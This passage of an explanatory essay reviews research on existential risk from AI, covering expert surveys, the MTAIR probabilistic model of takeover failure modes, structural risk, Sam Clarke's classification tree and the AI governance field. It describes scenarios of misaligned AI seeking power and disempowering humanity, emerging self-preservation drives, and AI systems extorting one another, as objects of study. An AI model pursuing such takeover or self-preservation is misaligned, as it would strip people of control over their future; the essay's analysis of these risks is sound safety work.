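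One commenter thought that people often defer without knowing it. When an expert gives technical reasons for an estimate of when advanced AI will arrive, listeners may believe they are judging the reasons when they are really trusting the expert. They also hear only the arguments the expert chose to pass on. Clarke replied to a similar comment that accepting an argument because one finds it convincing does not count as deference, though the discussion persuaded him that the concept of deference was even less clear than he had thought.

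He also ran a small survey, open to anyone, in which 91 forum users named the people they deferred to most on timelines. The most common answers were themselves and Ajeya Cotra, each at least twice as common as any other. Daniel Kokotajlo, Christiano, Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky came next. Some respondents may have named themselves because having their own view is more impressive, so the true amount of deference could be higher.

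These results are about timelines and forum users, so they don't show how the 75 researchers formed their opinions about scenarios. If the researchers borrowed opinions from one another, the medians are less informative than a sample of 75 suggests. But borrowing tends to make answers more alike, so it can't easily explain why the answers differed so much. Respondents could have been following rival authorities, but the correlations between scenarios would then probably be stronger.

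### From a map of disagreements to a model

A survey measures how much people disagree, but not where their reasoning diverges. *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment* (2019) tried to show these points of divergence in a diagram. Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah wrote it, as CHAI's notice *Rohin Shah Publishes “Clarifying Some Key Hypotheses in AI Alignment”* (2019) confirms. Clarke's 2020 essay on WFLL has a similar title but is a separate work.

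Each box in the diagram contains a hypothesis, an argument, a research approach or a scenario, and the arrows show which support or count against others. One hypothesis is that AI capabilities will suddenly jump. Another is that an AI system willing to accept correction will tend to repair small errors in its goals. Two researchers who reach different conclusions can trace the arrows back to the first question they disagreed on.

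The diagram covers only the alignment problem. A commenter pointed out that it omits deliberate misuse, the ways AI could raise the risk of nuclear war, and social questions such as whether AI developers will be careful by default. Cottier agreed that those subjects deserved similar work but thought too little had been written about them to map. That shortage is an example of the imbalance that worried Clarke and his co-authors.

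Clarke co-wrote the successor to this diagram, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), with Cottier, Martin and others. The report expands the map and begins to turn it into a model that can calculate probabilities. Each uncertain question becomes a node. An arrow from one node to another means that the answer to the first should affect the probability of the second, whether or not the first causes the second. Experts, or anyone using the software, can supply the probabilities. The plan was then to use Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer picks an answer to each question according to its probability, follows the arrows to see whether a catastrophe results, and repeats this many times to see how often each outcome occurs.

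*Modeling failure modes of high-level machine intelligence*, one of the posts behind the report, explains how the model handles takeover. WFLL 1 requires that no AI project or coalition has gained enough power to overcome everyone else, that the AI systems are misaligned, that society depends on them, and that the targets they pursue differ enough from what people want to cause an existential catastrophe. For example, with invented numbers, someone who gives these four conditions probabilities of 80%, 40%, 50% and 25%, each assuming that the earlier ones hold, would put WFLL 1 at 4%. A colleague who agrees on everything except society's dependence on AI, and puts that at 100%, would get 8%, so they disagree only about whether people could still do without AI.

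In the model, rough economic reasoning can also help estimate when one project could take over. Controlling more than half of the world economy is assumed to be enough, even if the project never attacks or manipulates anyone. The project's initial size and growth rate determine how long it would need to reach that share, which can then be compared with its lead over competitors. According to the post, far less might be enough, since Napoleon built his Grande Armée while conquering Europe, not before.

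The post cites the 2020 survey as evidence that researchers had little consensus on how to tell the failure modes apart. It acknowledges that the model is too black and white, ignores the chance of recovering from a temporary loss of control, and leaves out worlds where only some AI systems are aligned. It refers readers to Clarke and Martin's comparison for more detail.

Getting probabilities from experts raised the same difficulty that Clarke had run into. According to *Elicitation for modeling transformative AI risks*, asking when advanced AI will arrive is of little use if respondents disagree about what the term means. The team therefore planned to start with pile sorting, a method from anthropology in which experts group cards bearing terms from the field and explain their choices. At that point the team had tried it only on themselves, and they thought the map might turn out to be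 more valuable than any numbers.

### Newer surveys

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field (2025) asked a much broader group the more basic question of whether to worry at all. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had written machine learning papers, and received 111 responses, only about a tenth of them from people who worked on AI safety. He found two clusters of beliefs. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that it would have no goals of its own, that people could always turn it off, and that others overstated the catastrophic risks. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected drives such as self-preservation to emerge.

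About 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% also thought that such risks were generally overstated. The two answers are compatible, since one can take a danger seriously and still think that others exaggerate it. Many respondents didn't know the arguments behind the takeover scenarios. For example, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence", or had heard only the name. The term is the usual name for the argument, on Clarke's list, that some subgoals help with almost any final goal. (The paper's abstract says that only 21% had heard of it, but that is the share who knew it at least fairly well.)

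Field suggests that some scepticism about AI safety comes from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it, but his evidence is weak. In his survey, people who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, and people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. When he gave respondents a short passage on AI risk, their opinions barely changed. He also didn't ask them to compare the likelihood of different scenarios, so the survey doesn't update the results from 2020.

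How worried AI researchers appear can depend on how a survey question is worded. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that only 3% of AI researchers were *most* worried about out-of-control AI threatening human existence. This doesn't contradict Field's 77%, because a researcher can be concerned about extinction but more concerned about something else.

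*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to what Clarke had in mind. In this Delphi study, 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds in late 2025. The risks with the highest expected severity over the next five years were AI systems with dangerous capabilities, competition between developers or states, weapons and cyberattacks, concentrated power, and false information. The experts estimated a 21.5% chance that dangerous capabilities would cause catastrophic harm by 2030 if organisations and governments continue their current practices.

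"Catastrophic" here can mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, far short of an existential catastrophe. The categories also overlap. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could belong under either dangerous capabilities or weapons, and competition makes other failures more likely. Several rounds of discussion can clear up misunderstandings about a category but can't remove the overlap.

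In February 2026, the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* asked directly about priorities. The 59 respondents, all attendees of an invitation-only summit on existential risk, gave a median probability of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause. They wanted the field to put more effort into preventing people from using AI to seize power, which scored an average of +0.78 on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). Misaligned AI takeover, the subject of most of Clarke's work, scored −0.14. Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2032 leaned towards more effort on misaligned takeover, while those who expected human-level AI later wanted less.

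One respondent explained that all the issues were extremely important and that the answers mainly reflected which ones seemed most neglected, so the low score doesn't mean that respondents thought misaligned takeover was unlikely. Clarke was therefore right not to rank fields of work by the probability of each scenario.

Commenters also returned to the problem of independence. One objected that the organisers had invited people who already shared a set of views, given them memos by prominent advocates of those views, including several memos promoting work on AI-enabled human takeover, and then polled them. They guessed that the group represented about 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. An organiser accepted that the memos might have had some influence, but replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading them, and that attendees' votes had later determined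 which memos were most prominent.

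## What can go wrong besides AI takeover?

The specialists in the 2020 survey gave about half of the total probability to war, misuse and "other scenarios". Neither war nor misuse requires AI systems to take control. In 2022 Clarke published three pieces on such dangers and a fourth on the people trying to prevent them.

### Incentives as a cause of harm

Writers on AI risk often sort harms into accidents, where a system behaves in a way nobody intended, and misuse, where somebody uses it to do damage. The political scientists Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that both labels direct attention to the last step before the harm. They pointed to Europe's railways in 1914. Interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, and on one prominent reading this helped turn a crisis into a world war. The trains worked as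 designed, and nobody misused them. (Historians still argue over how much the railways mattered.)

Clarke and Whittlestone drew on this work in their January 2022 post *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*. They define structural causes as incentives that make even competent, well-meaning people more likely to do things that end in harm. They adapted an analogy from Zwetsloot and Dafoe, in which someone who wants to prevent avalanches can try to stop every hiker from setting one off or look at how steep the trails are. If many hikers could start an avalanche, stopping all but one of them would not prevent it.

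Clarke and Whittlestone treat structure as a perspective one can take on any risk, including accidents and misuse, so it makes no sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of some catastrophe is 10%, that better incentives alone would cut it to 4%, and that better engineering alone would cut it to 3%. Better incentives would then remove 60% of the risk and better engineering 70%, which add up to more than 100% and so can't be shares of one total. Clarke and Whittlestone suggest asking how much a change in incentives would reduce a particular risk, compared with other measures.

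They did think the perspective drew attention to two groups of risks. One is AI risks with structural causes, such as the crash in which an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in 2018. (The post wrongly describes the victim as a passenger.) According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, the car detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting the unit. More capable engineers might have helped, but they would have worked under the same pressure. WFLL 1 also belongs in this group, since competition drives people to hand over control.

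The other group consists of risks that AI helps to cause but that don't look like AI risks. For example, a state that uses AI to collect and process data better might learn to find its rival's hidden missiles and submarines. The rival would no longer be sure that it could retaliate after an attack, so it would have a reason to escalate first in a crisis. This could lead to war even if neither side used autonomous weapons.

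### Is "accident" the right word?

Clarke and Whittlestone added that the Uber crash could also be well described as an accident, since the engineers showed some incompetence. In the comments, the AI researcher David Krueger objected that he found it hard to believe the engineers hadn't realised what switching off the brake would do. He thought they put looking good ahead of safety, perhaps telling themselves that it made little difference or that they had no choice because their livelihoods depended on it.

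Clarke agreed, though he pointed out that he had also named bad incentives as a cause. By then he also doubted that the categories were useful. When something goes wrong, he wrote, the reason can be malintent, incompetence or the incentives, and "Often it's a complicated mixture of all three." Nobody can say what it means for one cause to "mostly" explain a risk, and he thought labelling risks that way added confusion.

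Krueger suggested borrowing from the law, which grades fault by what a person knew. Someone may intend a harm, foresee it as a side effect, know it might happen (recklessness), fail to notice a risk they should have noticed (negligence), or have had no way of knowing, which is the only case that counts as an accident. On this scale the Uber engineers look reckless or at least negligent. The scale is clearer than the word "accident", but it considers only one person's state of mind, so it leaves out the pressure that the next engineer would face.

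Several commenters on Krueger (2023), *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, defended the word "accident". Rohin Shah observed that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" suggests that nobody in particular was at fault. Krueger conceded the point but worried that blaming developers would lead people to think that more careful developers were the whole solution. Steven Byrnes wanted a way to distinguish an AI that kills everyone against its makers' wishes from one that does so because they wanted it to, since newcomers tend to assume the latter. Rob Bensinger thought the term "recklessness" would backfire, because researchers who don't feel reckless would conclude that the warning wasn't about them.

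Later writers still use the word in the sense that bothered Krueger. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reserves it for unintentional harm by developers who follow reasonable safety practices, citing the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. The example is awkward because engineers had warned against launching in the cold. The sociologist Diane Vaughan used the same disaster to explain how an organisation can come to accept warning signs as normal, and *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) applies the idea to AI companies. It argues that a company can complete every safety test and review and still drift towards failure, without negligence or malice. This extends the structural perspective from competition between companies to habits inside them. But the argument rests on three historical disasters, so it can't show how often organisations with the same habits avoid disaster.

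Clarke and Whittlestone's main advice had less success than their examples. In a 2023 post, Krueger recommended their post as a good primer, but he also said that the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural, which is the kind of claim they had advised against. He may have meant only that incentives are especially important in these risks, a vague category that one of their footnotes allows. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also treats structural risk as a category, alongside misuse, misalignment and mistakes. This category covers harms that nobody could have prevented just by changing one person's behaviour or one system's alignment or safety controls.

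DeepMind then concentrates on misuse and misalignment, reasoning that structural risks often need new norms or institutions, which an AI developer is badly placed to supply. This division of labour is sensible, but a developer can easily treat its own temptation to cut corners, which could cause misalignment, as someone else's responsibility.

### A tree of sources

In August 2022 Clarke tried to put all the sources of existential risk from AI in one diagram. He called *Classifying sources of AI x-risk* a "quick attempt" and didn't consider it fully satisfying. Its branches are:

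- Misaligned AI systems seek power and permanently disempower humanity.
- AI makes another source of existential risk worse.
  - Humanity gets stuck in a dystopia.
    - *Stable totalitarianism*: a small group uses AI to subjugate everyone else for a very long time.
    - *Value erosion*: competition shapes the future so strongly that people become powerless, even though no AI system has taken control from them.
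    - *A "lame" future*: people use AI to fix certain values or institutions in place for a very long time, and choose poorly.
  - AI leads to the use of a dangerous technology, such as an engineered pathogen, that causes extinction or a collapse without recovery.
- AI makes a risk factor worse, meaning something that raises the chance of an existential catastrophe without being one.
  - Conflict becomes more likely or more severe.
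  - Public reasoning deteriorates, for instance because people stop trusting any source of information.
- Powerful AI systems come into conflict with one another. One might threaten to create digital people who suffer, as a way of extorting something from those who care about them.

The tree separates futures that the 2020 survey grouped together. For example, a respondent who feared a "lame" future could only have put it under "other scenarios". Misuse had its own category in the survey but has no branch in the tree, because it can lead to several of the tree's outcomes. A terrorist could use AI to develop a pathogen, a dictator could use it for surveillance, and a lobby group could use it for persuasion.

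Nuclear war counts as a dangerous technology if it prevents civilisation from ever recovering, and as a risk factor if it only leaves countries poorer and more hostile. One commenter proposed grouping dangerous technology with the risk factors. Clarke agreed with most of the commenter's suggestions but defended this distinction, saying he meant cases where the technology itself directly causes the catastrophe, as when "a pathogen kills everyone". He admitted that the boundary was fuzzy. People trying to prevent a nuclear war cannot know in advance which category it would fall into, so the distinction is more useful for describing outcomes than for dividing up work.

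The commenter also wanted to rename the dystopia branch "long-term AI misuse", because the existing name seemed broad enough to cover nearly everything in the diagram. The new name would suit totalitarianism but fits value erosion poorly, since competition can wear away what people care about without anyone misusing AI.

Value erosion is hard to separate from takeover, too. WFLL 1 counts as takeover because AI systems with the wrong goals end up in charge. If the systems obeyed their owners and competition caused the same loss of human influence, as Kulveit and colleagues imagine, it would count as value erosion. People living through it might not be able to tell which was happening.

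### Long-term effects, good and bad

The tree contains only dangers. In *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI*, a 2022 paper for a conference on AI and ethics, Clarke and Whittlestone covered much of the same ground but also looked for benefits. They read papers on how AI affects society and picked out effects that might still matter to people many generations from now. Each effect had to change the chance of a global catastrophe or human extinction, help to lock in some important feature of the world, or make the world lastingly better or worse in another way, for example by ending all disease. They grouped the effects into five areas and researched each further. They give no search terms or rules for including papers, so the choice of areas depends on their judgement.

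| Area | How AI might help | How AI might do harm | Likely direction, in their view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific progress | Breakthroughs in medicine and clean energy | Easier access to dangerous pathogens | Very unclear |
| Cooperation and conflict | Better translation; agreements that commit rivals to disarm together | New weapons; automated escalation | More likely negative |
| Power and inequality | Economic growth that reduces poverty | Monopolies, unemployment and surveillance | More extreme inequality is a real possibility |
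| Public reasoning | Earlier warning of epidemics; better research tools | Mass persuasion; groups that no longer share sources | More reason for concern than for optimism |
| The values that steer the future | Help with moral reasoning and with avoiding arms races | Takeover by misaligned AI; value erosion | Either is possible |

AI takeover takes up half of one row. The paper also explains how some of the tree's branches might come about. Faster science is dangerous partly because of the "pacing problem", in which governments can't keep up with new technology. Developers know more about their products than regulators do, pay better salaries and lobby against change. A technology's effects are also hard to foresee while it is new and expensive to change once they are obvious.

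Clarke and Whittlestone illustrate value erosion with Japan, whose rulers largely eliminated firearms for more than 200 years. After 1853, the threat of Western colonisation forced the country to take them up again, against the wishes of its elite. The harm from such competition has so far been limited because humans need some minimum of wellbeing to survive and keep competing. Digital people, computer simulations of people that might be conscious, might have no such minimum. Competition could push them to edit their own preferences to become ever more productive. AI would then make the worst outcome of competition worse even if competition grew no fiercer. This is among the most speculative scenarios in the paper, since it requires AI research to make digital people possible.

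A power grab could also last longer than past ones. A ruling group could embed its aims in AI systems, which, unlike human successors, might reliably pursue the same plans for a very long time.

The pessimistic conclusions deserve some caution. Clarke and Whittlestone had particular trouble finding work on how AI could reduce inequality in a lasting way, and a literature review covers only the benefits that someone has written about. They asked for more research on AI's possible benefits. Their judgement about conflict has firmer support, because more attention and investment were going to capabilities that make conflict worse than to those that help people cooperate.

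### Two later classifications

Clarke's tree treats conflict and damaged public reasoning as conditions that make some other catastrophe more likely. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, gives such damage a larger role. In the familiar *decisive* type, a superintelligent AI causes one abrupt and enormous event. In the *accumulative* type, many smaller harms, such as misinformation, lost privacy and economic disruption, weaken society until some shock causes a collapse it can't recover from. Kasirzadeh compares this with greenhouse gases, where each emission seems minor. If this is right, work on the everyday harms of AI is also work on existential risk, although the people working on each often regard their subjects as separate.

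Kasirzadeh doesn't say how much damage would bring society to the critical threshold, which makes the accumulative hypothesis hard to test. Some of the older stories also don't fit the division. WFLL 2 combines a long build-up with a sudden crisis, and WFLL 1 has neither an abrupt event nor a final collapse.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, by Ze Shen Chin, describes each of six risks along seven dimensions instead of placing them in a single tree. The dimensions include whether anyone intends the harm, whether one AI agent or several are involved, and whether the path to disaster is linear. Chin calls a path "structural" if it is non-linear, with feedback loops or cascading failures. Treating "structural" as one property among several is closer to Clarke and Whittlestone's advice than DeepMind's separate category is. However, Clarke and Whittlestone's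 definition concerned incentives, while Chin's concerns the shape of the causal chain.

Chin cites the "flash crash" of May 2010 as a precedent for gradual loss of control. Automated trading helped erase almost $1 trillion from the value of American shares, though prices rebounded within half an hour. The crash took minutes, but traders had spent years handing decisions to algorithms. Chin also includes a danger that is not in Clarke's tree, greenhouse gas emissions from data centres.

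The dimensions are less useful for sorting risks. Chemical, biological and nuclear weapons get the same values as cyberattacks on six of the seven dimensions, differing only in whether the harm requires humans to act. Chin also classes the harm from such weapons as mostly confined to those directly involved, which is hard to reconcile with a pathogen that spreads to strangers. The step-by-step pathways are more practical because they show where somebody could intervene. For example, a developer might limit what a design tool can do to prevent a biological attack. Gradual loss of control offers no such early step because it begins with capable AI that people want, so people mostly have to intervene later, by shaping how society adopts it.

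### Who works on these problems?

Clarke's January 2022 overview, *The longtermist AI governance landscape*, describes the people trying to shape norms, laws and institutions out of concern for AI's effects on the very distant future. He orders their work from research to practice. Strategy researchers decide which broad goals are worth pursuing. For example, if AI capabilities were going to jump suddenly, only a few developers would matter, and governance should focus on them. Tactics researchers look for plans that serve those goals, such as a way to distribute the profits from AI. Policy developers turn plans into precise proposals, advocates work out whom to approach and when, and civil servants or companies carry the proposals out. Others recruit and train newcomers for all of this work.

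Implementation also informs strategy, since researchers need to know what a government might accept. One commenter doubted that any AI governance idea had yet gone all the way from strategy to implementation, and asked for examples from climate or nuclear policy.

Because AI's future was so uncertain, Clarke preferred policies that would help in many situations, such as government monitoring of AI development. He also favored a few specific policies that seemed obviously good, such as keeping AI out of nuclear command systems. He warned that a bad policy could do harm, and in a later comment in *All of Sam Clarke's Comments + Replies*, he suggested one way this could happen. Alignment research probably becomes more productive as developers get close to human-level AI, so heavy regulation in the leading countries could deprive the leading developers of their most useful research time before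 a rival catches up.

Clarke guessed that about 60 people worked in AI governance out of concern for the very long term. His lists of organisations suggest a much bigger field, but he accepted a correction from Luke Muehlhauser of the funder Open Philanthropy, who posts as lukeprog. Muehlhauser pointed out that very few people at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank on the lists, looked at the issues this way, and that those who did were a minority even at DeepMind and OpenAI.

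The 2026 survey of AI safety leaders included almost as many people from a single summit as Clarke had guessed worked in the entire AI governance field, though not all of those surveyed worked in governance. The European Union's AI Act, which was still a draft when he wrote, became law in 2024.
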